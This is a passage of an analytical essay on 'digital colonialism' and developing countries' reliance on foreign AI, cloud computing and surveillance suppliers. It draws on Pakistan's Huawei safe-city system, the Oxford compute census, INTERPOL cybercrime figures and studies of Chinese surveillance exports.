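The vocabulary of empire has become popular. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian counts more than 1,000 academic citations for Kwet's article and more than 2,000 for an earlier one by Couldry and Mejias. Slobodian shares much of their worry about technology companies but thinks that "empire" adds outrage but very little analysis.

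The main objection to the term "digital colonialism" is that it confuses consent with conquest. Colonial subjects almost certainly knew they had been conquered, whereas most people never see their data being harvested. A ministry that buys a filter signs a contract and can usually let it lapse. If both cases are colonial, the word no longer distinguishes a bad deal from an occupation, and the two call for different responses because a government can renegotiate a bad deal.

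Defenders of the label answer that consent is often empty. Couldry and Mejias liken clicking "I agree" to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud to people who could not understand it. The comparison fits someone installing an app better than a government with lawyers. Another approach is to define digital colonialism so that consent does not matter. A definition by Marker and colleagues, which *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* adopts, covers the extraction of citizens' data by Western firms "with or without their explicit consent". This answers the objection, but it also groups states that had no choice with states that compared suppliers and chose well.

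The worked bargain suggests a way to criticise such deals without any claim about conquest. The state genuinely consented to the sole supplier's terms, but they were still bad, so the deal can be called exploitative.

Critics of the label also stress that governments in poorer countries have their own aims and use suppliers to pursue them. Slobodian's history complicates this reply, though Slobodian is a critic of the label too. Empires rarely ruled by force alone, and relied on local middlemen, known as compradors, and on goods that local people wanted. So the fact that a ministry wanted the system, and that a local company profits from reselling it, does not settle whether the relationship is colonial. It is a reason to examine who is harmed, since they may not be the officials and resellers who gain.

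Slobodian also argues that many users of big technology companies profit from them, because their pension funds own the shares. This argument applies little to weak states. More than half of Americans hold such shares directly or indirectly, but few people in Malawi do.

The label is also hard to apply to China. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* criticises Couldry and Mejias for treating colonialism as a fixed essence detached from particular histories, and singles out their handling of China.

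### The Beijing Effect in Pakistan

*The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) gives the fullest account of what host governments want. It describes both a push from Chinese companies, which promote cables, data centres and camera systems abroad, and a pull from governments, which want the equipment and are attracted to China's idea of "data sovereignty", meaning state control over data flows. Many analysts believed that China exports a ready-made authoritarian model along with its equipment, but Erie and Streinz, two legal scholars, think this understates the buyers' role. The title plays on the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to follow European Union rules worldwide even where no law requires it.

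Their evidence comes from documents and interviews in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. Police in Punjab wanted help with public order in a country that had fought terrorism for decades. In 2016 Huawei won an $84.7 million contract for a "safe city" system in Lahore with about 10,000 cameras. It later emerged that the camera cabinets contained undisclosed Wi-Fi transmitters. The network was meant for police work and traffic control, but the Pakistani military and intelligence services have since used it too.

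Pakistan could also push back. In October 2020 its telecommunications regulator banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, then lifted the ban eleven days later. Lawyers told Erie and Streinz that the episode reflected struggles inside Pakistan, not pressure from China. But TikTok is easier to switch off than most of what Chinese firms supply. Huawei, for example, powers the exchange point in Islamabad through which internet providers pass traffic to one another.

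Erie and Streinz conclude that data sovereignty is "illusory" for most developing countries. A state needs control over the companies that run the equipment as well as storage within its borders, and Chinese companies answer in varying degrees to the Communist Party. "Illusory" seems too strong for the evidence. They admit that they cannot say how far private Chinese firms obey the party, and they cite reports that Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi have refused some official requests for data. They also say that sovereignty always comes in degrees. Pakistan seems to have gained control over its own population and some leverage over suppliers, while exposing itself to a foreign government it cannot inspect.

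Buying from an American supplier instead of a Chinese one carries its own risk of spying. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that large American technology firms were sharing data with the National Security Agency, and Erie and Streinz think the resulting loss of trust helped Chinese firms abroad. They argue that the best way to compete with China is to offer developing countries alternatives with believable safeguards against spying and cut-offs.

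### Sovereignty against citizens

People within a country can have conflicting interests, but both critics and defenders of imported technology tend to speak of "the country" as if it had a single interest. For example, a ministry that controls a content filter could use it to remove a real video of an opposition leader as well as a fake investment video.

In 2012 Pakistan's government sought bids for a national system to filter and block web addresses. After activists ran a shaming campaign, five leading technology companies pledged not to supply it. Two Chinese companies and one Canadian company stayed silent, and the Canadian company eventually provided a modified system. Dependence on foreign suppliers had briefly protected Pakistani citizens from their own state, until one supplier was willing to sell. In Lahore, members of civil society told Erie and Streinz that the safe-city authority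 was exceeding its legal powers by removing online material it disliked.

A state's gain in autonomy can be a loss for its people. A state that censors efficiently rates highly on what Krasner calls domestic sovereignty. Yew and colleagues quote Jiang and Belli's warning that projects labelled "digital sovereignty" often disguise a wish for tighter control. Even ACTS's *Data was never free*, an African think tank's defence of digital sovereignty as justice for past wrongs, acknowledges the objection that sovereignty claims can shield governments from citizens. China's Great Firewall is the obvious example, and Slobodian thinks it helps explain why writers who denounce digital empires seldom call for digital nationalism.

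Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed sovereignty over data about themselves, asserting rights to own, control, access and possess it against the federal government's claims.

The objection does not make foreign control better, since a foreign vendor is even less accountable to local citizens than a bad government is. It also applies more to some defensive services than to others. Moderation and camera systems give a state new power over its people, but patching the tax office's servers gives it almost none, so worry about censorship is a poor reason to leave that work to a foreign firm.

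### Observations that would count against the critique

Most of the critique's factual claims could be tested, though its authors have mainly illustrated them with cases.

| Claim | A test | What would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers gain more from a country's data than they give back | Train a filter with and without that country's data, then compare its accuracy there and elsewhere | Most of the improvement appears in that country |
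| Imported threat definitions fit badly | Ask local reviewers to re-judge a sample of what the system flagged and what it let through | Errors are no more common than in the supplier's home market |
| Imports stunt local industry | Follow security firms and staff in similar states, some of which sign a large foreign contract | Local firms and teams grow as fast in the states that import |
| Training ties staff to one vendor | Give trained staff a task on a rival's tools | They manage after brief retraining |
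| Dependent states cannot refuse | Collect cases in which an importer turned down a supplier or its home government | Refusals go unpunished, even for states with no other supplier |

The first test needs the supplier's cooperation, which a state could demand in the contract. The third is the hardest to run fairly, because states that sign large foreign contracts may already differ from those that do not. The test of refusals is biased because states that expect punishment will not refuse, so a record of unpunished refusals may come only from states that knew they were safe.

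Spying by a supplier's home government is even harder to test for. Proof usually depends on a leak, as it did with Snowden, so years without evidence should lower suspicion only slightly. No observation could refute the fifth premise, that such a relationship deserves to be called colonial.

The digital colonialism critique and ordinary bargaining theory both predict that importers will let their own skills shrink, so evidence of this would not distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when a second supplier arrives from a rival power. Under bargaining theory, the first supplier then has to offer better terms. The critique suggests that both suppliers would extract data and crowd out local firms in the same way, so the state's position should hardly improve. Comparing contracts before and after a rival's entry would therefore be a better test than counting how many systems a country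 imports.

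## Counts and surveys: who has the capacity, and what the others want

Kwet's profit shares measure control of the digital world only indirectly. Researchers at the University of Oxford measure it more directly by counting the places where cloud companies rent out AI chips and noting whose companies and chips are involved.

### How the Oxford census works

Public cloud providers rent computing power to anyone who pays. They group their data centres into "regions", each a cluster of linked sites, and list the chips available to rent in each one. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) searched six providers' lists in October 2023 for five chip models made by Nvidia, the American market leader. Three of the providers were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent).

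The paper found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, had at least one of the AI chips it counted. It sorted the countries by what the chips could do. "Compute North" countries had chips powerful enough to train large models. "Compute South" countries had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running models that someone else has trained. Countries with no AI chips in the public cloud were "Compute Deserts". By the paper's country figures, seventeen countries belonged to the North and thirteen to the South.

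The South included Switzerland and Taiwan as well as Peru, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. So the labels describe what customers could rent in a country, not how rich or technically skilled it is.

The census also counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and the providers keep the numbers secret. China had slightly more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 against 22, but eight of the nine regions with the newest chip, the H100, were American. The ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed generally thought that American regions also had more of any given chip, which would mean that the census understates the American lead.

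### Territory, ownership and chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) extended the census to nine providers that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market, adding the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. It split "compute sovereignty" into three levels: whether the machines are on a country's territory, whether its companies own the data centres, and whether its companies supply the chips.

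ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results as 225 cloud regions, of which 132 have AI chips. Those 132 are in 33 countries, 24 of which have chips suited to training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* puts the number of countries with AI chips at 32, and Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* puts it at 34. The differences may come from updates to the data or from counting Hong Kong separately, and they don't change the overall pattern.

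| Level | Question | Result for the 132 regions with AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | Where do the machines stand? | 27 in the European Union, 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 57 elsewhere |
| Ownership | Whose companies run them? | American firms run 87, Chinese firms 39, European firms 6 |
| Chips | Whose companies supply the chips? | Only the United States and China have any domestic supplier |

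The European Union has many of the regions on its soil (27), but foreign firms must run at least 21 of them, because European firms run six at most. No European country has a domestic supplier of the chips. American chipmakers supply more than 95 per cent of the world's total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. China has its own suppliers, but their share must be small.

In South America only Brazil hosts AI chips in the public cloud, and in Africa only South Africa does. The earlier census, in October 2023, also found them in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but only the old V100. Either the providers have retired those chips or the researchers stopped counting them. The number of cloud regions in the European Union rose from 11 to 27 between the two rounds, and the three added European firms explain at most six of the 16 extra regions. The two rounds can't be read as a trend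 because they covered different providers and probably different chips.

### Countries tied to one power, and countries with two

The October 2023 data also show which power's companies each country relies on. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) counts availability zones, a smaller unit of one to three large linked data centres. It found 316 zones in 37 countries outside the United States and mainland China, 219 American and 97 Chinese. All the zones in Malaysia and Thailand were Chinese, while all those in Switzerland, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Taiwan were American.

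That list is out of date. Malaysia now hosts Amazon as well as Alibaba, and S&P Global (2026) lists Thailand among the places where Amazon opened facilities in 2025. Both countries once relied only on Chinese providers and can now choose between Chinese and American ones.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also tested whether trade, pressure from the great powers or the host government's own choice explains why countries end up with one power's data centres. They estimated the odds that a zone in a given country is American from the country's trade, security ties and history of military disputes with each power. A shift of one standard deviation towards American imports multiplied the odds by about 1.46, which would raise an even chance to 59 per cent. A similar shift towards security cooperation with the United States multiplied them by 1.35, while a shift towards past conflict with it multiplied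 them by 0.67, which would lower an even chance to 40 per cent.

Countries that had quarrelled with a great power have fewer of its data centres, and the researchers take this as a sign that host governments choose whose data centres to accept. A great power trying to spread its influence might instead have pushed its data centres into those countries. But the same pattern would appear if companies avoided hostile countries by choice or on their home governments' orders. The sample is also small, and when the researchers allowed each country its own baseline, the effects kept the same direction but were no longer statistically significant.

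A wider survey, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), includes poorer countries. It covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, drawn from news reports and government announcements up to late 2024. American companies were the only identified operators, by value of investment, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

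The 2023 Oxford census found no cloud regions in Ghana, Zambia, Senegal, Bangladesh, Kenya or Namibia, so it leaves out their foreign-run data centres. The two sources also disagree about Norway, where the Oxford researchers found only American zones. They probably differ because Richardson and colleagues included smaller and planned projects. However, Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which made up 36 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, American firms accounted for about 75 per cent of the value.

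Having both American and Chinese companies in the country is a hedge for a ministry only if the ministry could move its systems from one to the other, and lock-in may prevent that. Kenya might have an American and a Chinese data centre because two companies saw a market there, not because its government wanted a hedge.

### What a count of public cloud leaves out

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adopts the Oxford method because it is cheap, open and repeatable. The method leaves out private clusters, government supercomputers and smaller providers, and some of what it omits is very large. In October 2023, the United Arab Emirates had no public cloud region with the listed AI chips. Abu Dhabi's government now has a $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud with more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Oracle, which runs it, is not among the nine providers in the later census.

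Low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres in June 2025, according to World Bank figures. But computing power is easily traded across borders, so companies and governments can also rent it from abroad. The United States accounts for an estimated 87 per cent of cloud exports. The Decoder reports that Kenyan start-ups already rent capacity overseas and work at night, when it is cheaper.

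For defence, the census's biggest omission is how much computing each task needs. A filter for scam messages is far smaller than a frontier model and can run on old chips, so a Compute South country, or even a Desert with a few machines in a ministry, could run one. Finding software flaws with a frontier model takes more computing, but the state would usually send its code to the supplier's computers, wherever they are. A local cloud region doesn't determine whether the state can defend itself in either case. The census is better evidence of who could train a large model and which governments have legal power over the machines.

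### Response teams, police and reported losses

People matter to defence at least as much as chips, but counts of them are rougher. Shadowserver sends its reports to 201 response teams from 135 countries. A team may have three people or three hundred, and a country missing from the list may have a team that never signed up.

In a survey by the international police organisation INTERPOL (2025), 90 per cent of African countries reported that their law enforcement or prosecution needed "significant improvement". Police forces that hope for foreign training have some reason to say this, but the share is high enough that the need is probably real in most of these countries.

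INTERPOL's next assessment drew on survey data from 36 African member countries. INTERPOL (2026) reports that AI was involved in 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes and that 72 per cent of the countries surveyed had scam centres. Reported losses rose from 192 million dollars to 484 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* dates these figures to 2024 and 2025.

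The 55 per cent figure is the weakest of these numbers. A victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a fraudulent email, and INTERPOL itself describes AI readiness among African police as alarmingly low, so police probably cannot classify most cases reliably. "Involved" might also cover anything from a translated message to a fully automated attack. The sample is also in some doubt, since OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) ties the figure to 26 countries.

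Recorded losses could have risen because crime rose, because more victims reported it, or because police kept better records. If victims reported a tenth of their losses in 2024 and a quarter in 2025, the total would be two and a half times as large with no change in crime, which almost exactly matches the recorded rise. Nothing suggests that reporting improved so quickly, but better reporting may explain part of the increase.

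The total is also suspiciously small. It averages about 13 million dollars for each of the 36 countries, or about 44 cents for each of Africa's 1.1 billion mobile subscribers. Underreporting on this scale could affect whether a state imports protection. In the worked bargain, an imported service cost 5 a year and stopped 80 per cent of damage worth 100. A government that saw only a fraction r of the damage would estimate the saving at 80r. If r were below about 6 per cent, it would wrongly refuse to buy the service, and nobody in the ministry would notice the mistake.

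INTERPOL's figures come partly from suppliers of security products, including Fortinet and TrendAI. Mastercard, Shadowserver and the security company S2W also contributed data, and Britain's foreign ministry paid for the wider programme. TrendAI's count of some 600,000 sextortion detections depends on where its customers are. This does not make the data false, but several of the contributors gain if African governments conclude that they need more protection. African states also rely partly on foreigners to measure the problem.

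Foreign help has produced results. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) describes Operation Serengeti 2.0, in which INTERPOL coordinated police from 18 African countries and Britain in the summer of 2025, using intelligence from private companies. The police made 1,209 arrests and recovered 97.4 million dollars, equal to a fifth of the losses reported that year. Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu, who wrote the analysis, concludes that Africa has enough treaties but lacks institutions that can act on information together. INTERPOL likewise points to the lack of real-time data sharing between banks, telecoms companies and police, which a better foreign model would not fix.

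### What governments want

Governments that have money mostly say they want independence but buy foreign components. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed projects up to June 2026. It counts a project only if the government ties it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into computing, models or data. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects whose open-weight starting model is named, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

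The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026. This may reflect a move towards independence, or more projects not disclosing their foreign partners.

The poorest states account for very little of the spending. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. One African project that CNAS tracks, a shared computing centre led by the University of Cape Town, has a reported grant of about 4.2 million dollars, while the budget for Abu Dhabi's cloud is more than 800 times as large. These totals include both money already spent and planned spending that may never happen.

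Studies of strategies and laws show what richer governments want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that countries motivated by technological sovereignty want control of sensitive data, secure infrastructure and less reliance on foreign technology. Yew and colleagues find the same aim in national AI policies, which prioritise measures such as keeping data at home, sovereign clouds and multilingual models. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now go further, insisting on full control of how a foreign cloud operates and, in some cases, on majority local ownership. Huynh describes the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four levels of sovereignty and aims to keep non-European providers away from sensitive work. Few weak states could pass such a law and still find a supplier willing to comply.

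Surveys of executives point the same way, but they covered companies, not ministries in poor countries. Kyndryl, which manages other firms' computer systems, surveyed 3,700 technology leaders in 21 countries. According to Delphi Digital's *Cloud Walls*, 83 per cent said data sovereignty had become more important and 65 per cent had changed their cloud strategy. Kyndryl has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells help with such changes. Delphi Digital also estimates that moving work from a global cloud to a local one adds 20 to 30 per cent to its cost, so the 65 per cent who acted are better evidence than the 83 per cent who expressed a view. In a British survey cited by ITPro, 60 per cent of industry leaders were concerned about relying on American cloud services.

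African leaders have called for both foreign technology and control over their own security. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, told reporters that Africa was open to deals with any supplier that could deliver the chips. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, argued in May 2025 that Africa could not outsource its peace and security, and called for an African version of NATO's promise of collective defence. These positions are compatible, because a government can want foreign chips and still want its own people to decide what runs on them.

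Seven speakers discussed AI and cyber defence in developing economies at the United Nations Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025, so the session offers individual opinions rather than survey data. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025) records that Philipp Grabensee, a lawyer and former chair of an internet company, made the strongest case for importing. Grabensee argued that only the United States and China had the large language models that defence needed, so developing countries should quickly "cut deals" for access. Ram Mohan, an internet executive, thought a country with skilled people could overtake richer ones. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat, worried that talk of AI would distract from basics that many countries still lack, such as a national response team and trained police.

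Two of the seven came from Latin America: the moderator, Olga Cavalli, who heads Argentina's national defence faculty, and Luis Adrián Salazar, a former technology minister of Costa Rica, where cyber attacks in 2022 hit the financial system, social security and hospitals. Salazar said that developing countries were thinking about poverty and access to water, not AI, and that cyber security had become a priority only when the attacks made essential services fail. The strongest call for deals came instead from someone who did not represent a government.

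### Cannot build, or will import

The counts are strong evidence that most states cannot build frontier models. The major public clouds have no AI chips in about 160 countries, and the gaps in the census are far too small to hide 160 national AI industries. The evidence that these states will import their defence is much weaker, because they could instead pool resources with their neighbours, run a small open-weight model or do nothing. The census data for a country without a cloud region would be the same in each case.

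Salazar's account and the underreported losses both make it seem quite likely that states will do nothing, at least until a serious attack. Mohan added that preparation attracts less funding than crisis response. If that is right, imports should come in bursts after attacks, when the state is desperate and its bargaining position is weakest.

The evidence that host governments choose between the powers covers only the 37 countries that had a cloud region, and these tend to be rich or large. It gives some support to the idea that such states hedge, but it cannot show what a state does when no company has offered to build there.

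A better survey would measure how much money and accuracy officials would give up for independence from foreign suppliers. Researchers could ask them to choose between a free foreign fraud filter that sends its logs abroad and a local one that costs money and catches half as much fraud, then vary the price, the accuracy and the supplier's country. Polls on whether the public trusts American or Chinese technology would be a poor substitute, since people may distrust a supplier and still prefer its filter to none. Some officials would still hide a preference that looks unpatriotic, but what governments have actually bought is harder to disguise.

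## Trade data: who buys AI surveillance systems and from whom

Surveillance systems are the best-measured precedent for imported AI defence. Governments have bought cameras, face recognition software and police control rooms from abroad since at least 2008, which sellers have described as public safety products. Researchers can count these sales because companies tend to announce them, whereas ministries seldom disclose purchases of defensive tools such as fraud filters.

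Importing an AI surveillance system can reduce a government's autonomy, for example if the supplier's staff run it from abroad, and citizens' freedom, for example if police use the cameras to follow opposition politicians. Either loss can occur without the other. A dictatorship that builds its own cameras can repress its citizens without depending on a foreign supplier, while a democracy that pays a foreign firm to guard its power stations may depend heavily on that firm without monitoring its citizens. Trade statistics mostly concern the loss of freedom, so contracts and leaked files are better evidence of the loss of autonomy.

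### Collecting 1,636 deals

The April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, records 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. The researchers began with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Software extracted the exporting country, importing country, year and company, and research assistants checked the entries, which left 313 genuine deals. The researchers then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in the report, which raised the total to 1,377. Because Carnegie had written its report to warn about surveillance, its list of companies might have been lopsided, so they added the surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a commercial database, which brought the total to 1,636.

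China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215, together only 28 per cent of the total. In the narrower group of "smart city" deals, which are for systems that monitor whole cities, China made 158 and Germany came second with 124.

The category is broad. It includes a German security system for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. Sales to private companies count too, because many are subcontracts for governments. Only about 5 per cent of the deals have a known price, with a median price of 22.5 million dollars for Chinese sales and 21.5 million for the rest. The data therefore cover announcements and can't show how much equipment changed hands or whether it worked.

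### China's lead and its customers

China exports a great deal of everything, so a count of its AI deals proves little. Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods from United Nations trade statistics, which they judged closest to ten "frontier technologies" such as robotics, drones and genomics. Some of the matches are loose, and one category is steam turbines. For each technology and each pair of countries, they note only whether any trade took place, then estimate

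trade = β₀ + β₁ China + β₂ AI + β₃ (China × AI) + controls

"China" is 1 when China is the exporter and 0 otherwise, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls are both countries' GDP and the distance between them. β₁ measures China's lead over other exporters in ordinary frontier goods, which is about zero. β₃ measures China's extra lead in surveillance AI.

To study buyers, the researchers replace "China" with a variable for autocracies and weak democracies, defined as countries scoring below 7 on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The table gives the main results in percentage points. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

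| Comparison, relative to other frontier goods | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China against all other exporters | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| China against the United States alone | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies against mature democracies, buying from anyone | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| The same buyers, Chinese sales only | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same buyers, American sales only | −1.5 | 7.7 |

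The 47-point figure exaggerates China's lead, because most of the countries in that comparison seem to sell no surveillance AI. The 17-point lead over the United States is more informative. The researchers counted only sales to the hundred largest economies, of which China sold to 83 and the United States to 57. Beraja and colleagues suggest that Chinese firms gained from state subsidies and from police contracts at home, which gave them government data, such as street camera footage, to train their AI on.

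The claim that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI holds only relative to their other imports. They are 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import ordinary frontier goods, but this gap shrinks by 3.3 points for surveillance AI. So after allowing for GDP and distance, they are about as likely as a mature democracy to buy it from a given country. Without those adjustments they buy less, averaging 8.5 deals each against 18.2 for mature democracies.

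The lean in China's own sales is clearer, though a standard error of 10 points means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. Chinese aid doesn't explain it, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy. The bans that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on some sales from 2018 don't explain it either. Before the bans, American sales leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, but that lean disappears once later deals are included. Other American companies probably sold more to less democratic buyers in those later years.

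These buyers made an average of 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States. Nearly two-thirds were with other suppliers.

These comparisons assume that companies are equally willing to announce their sales, but an American firm may keep quiet about a sale to a dictatorship. When Beraja and colleagues left out the United States, China's lead over the remaining exporters hardly changed. That check cannot support the contrast between Chinese and American customers, which still depends on American companies announcing sales to dictatorships as readily as their other sales.

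### Buyers without AI of their own, and buyers in turmoil

The finding most relevant to technologically weak states appears only in a footnote and an appendix. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those with more AI investment at home were less likely to buy surveillance AI from China. The estimate is −0.159 with a standard error of 0.002. Investment and Chinese origin are both measured in standard deviations, so the estimate isn't a simple change in probability. Its direction fits the theory that states with the widest gap between what they can make and what they can import will import most. Investment may also reflect other things, such as having engineers who can judge a vendor's offer.

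Beraja and colleagues also tested whether governments buy when they feel threatened. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events in news reports, and asked whether autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to sign Chinese deals in years with more unrest, controlling for each country's usual purchases and for worldwide changes from year to year. One standard deviation more unrest raised the chance of a Chinese deal by 7.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.1. Adding controls for each country's own trend, trade and GDP raised the estimate to about 9.7. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, which the researchers take as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but Chinese construction investment did not. Mature democracies showed no link between unrest and Chinese deals.

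The evidence that governments facing unrest turn to China in particular is weaker. The equivalent estimate for American sales is 11 points, with a standard error of 15, so the American effect could be as large as the Chinese one. The measure of unrest is also loose, because its 18 million events include public demands and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

### Imports and weaker elections

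Beraja and colleagues built an index of election quality from data on whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased, whether there was violence and whether monitors attended. They compared the years around 2006 with those around 2019 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Each extra standard deviation of Chinese AI imports in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index (standard error 0.209), about four-fifths of the index's standard deviation across the hundred largest economies.

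It does not show that the imports did the damage. The researchers themselves write that the imports and the decline "may be joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control, and several of their other results support this reading:

- American surveillance AI, bought in years of unrest, goes with a fall of 0.671. The standard error is 0.360, so the estimate is rough, but it gives no reason to blame Chinese technology especially.
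- Chinese smart-city systems, which are the most obvious tools for watching a population, go with a fall of 0.206 and a standard error of 0.240, which is indistinguishable from no effect.
- On the questions about fair elections alone, the estimate is slightly positive, at 0.091, with a standard error of 0.340.
- The index counts post-election riots as a sign of poor institutions, so picking out years of unrest may build in part of the decline. Controlling for total unrest leaves the estimate at −0.687, however, so this is probably not the main explanation.

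Of the 21 countries that imported more Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, nearly one time in five.

A proven effect on elections would be a harm to citizens, but the regressions do not measure how much a government gave up to its supplier.

### What buyers wanted

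The political scientist Sheena Greitens counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese policing platforms between 2008 and 2019 (*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, 2020). She counted only platforms that combined data from sources such as cameras and criminal records for a command centre, so buying Chinese cameras alone didn't qualify. Huawei claimed more than 100 countries and regions but declined to give her a list.

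Countries were more likely to adopt these platforms if they mattered strategically to China or had high crime rates. Their level of democracy made little difference, and the adopters include France and Germany. This is compatible with the 22-point lean, because Greitens looked only at whether a country had a Chinese platform. The difference is also modest in the raw figures of Beraja and colleagues, at 2.2 Chinese deals for the average autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 for the average mature democracy.

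Mayors, governors and local police chiefs often make the first decision to buy. They want results on crime or tourism before the next election, and a closed Chinese system is quicker to set up than the open systems American officials prefer, even if it is harder to adapt later. The official who signs the contract may have left office by the time the lock-in becomes expensive.

It is unclear whether these buyers got the safety they paid for. In 2020 Greitens found that rigorous evidence on the platforms' effects outside China was "thin to nonexistent", although company brochures advertised falling crime in Kenya and Ecuador. Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network, publishing through Britain's Institute of Development Studies in March 2026, still found no compelling evidence of less crime or terrorism in the 11 African countries they studied, according to Global Issues' *Rapid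 Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). In the worked bargain, the imported service stopped 80 per cent of the damage, but a state that accepts conditions for a system of unknown value may be getting a bad deal even if the conditions are mild.

### Loans, technicians and data clauses

The 11 African governments in the study spent at least two billion dollars on face recognition and car tracking. The true total is higher, because surveillance budgets are often secret, two governments gave no figures and the accounts of the other nine were incomplete. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11, which is less surprising given that the study set out to map Chinese surveillance technology.

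The loss of autonomy begins with the loans. ADF Magazine, which has links to the American military, reports research finding that the loans were conditional on buying Chinese technology and services. Nigeria spent the most, over 470 million dollars. The packages also include training, technical assistance and money for maintenance. A government that accepts a package cannot invite rival bids for the equipment, and in Hirschman's terms, finding a substitute will be slow and painful.

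Manila agreed the "Safe Philippines" project with Huawei and a Chinese state contractor in 2018. A Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos, or 94 per cent, for 12,000 cameras and a national command centre. The whole project works out at roughly 33,000 dollars a camera, about four times as much as Huawei's system in Lahore, which is part of what Erie and Streinz call the Beijing Effect. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the Philippine one also covered links between the police, fire service, prisons and emergency line, but a buyer who cannot invite other bids has no better way to check a price.

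*When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (Feldstein, 2020) cites press reports that Huawei technicians worked directly with security forces in Uganda and Serbia to install face recognition cameras.

Some governments have tried to limit foreign suppliers' access to these systems. When Philippine legislators worried about Chinese access, the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data and manage the project. The director of Malta's Huawei project went further, saying that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support. Malta's limits are stronger than a promise to store data locally, because a technician with remote access can copy data from a server anywhere. But they require local people who can repair the system, which a technologically weak state may not have. Greitens found no systematic public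 information on how many contracts contain such terms.

None of these clauses protects citizens from their own government. Residents in Malta objected to the face recognition itself, which a Maltese operator can misuse as easily as a Chinese one.

Bulelani Jili's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (DFRLab, 2023) lists price, availability and gaps in infrastructure as the main reasons the technology attracts African leaders. It warns against romanticising their freedom to choose. The warning is fair, but it points to poverty and a shortage of competing offers more than to pressure from Beijing. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025) describes the result as a leasing of sovereignty and counts 16 African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology.

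### Geedge's exported firewall

Until 2025, outsiders had mostly allegations about what suppliers could do inside a customer's system, the best known of which concerned the African Union's headquarters. Then more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. InterSecLab, a research group that studied the files, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify.

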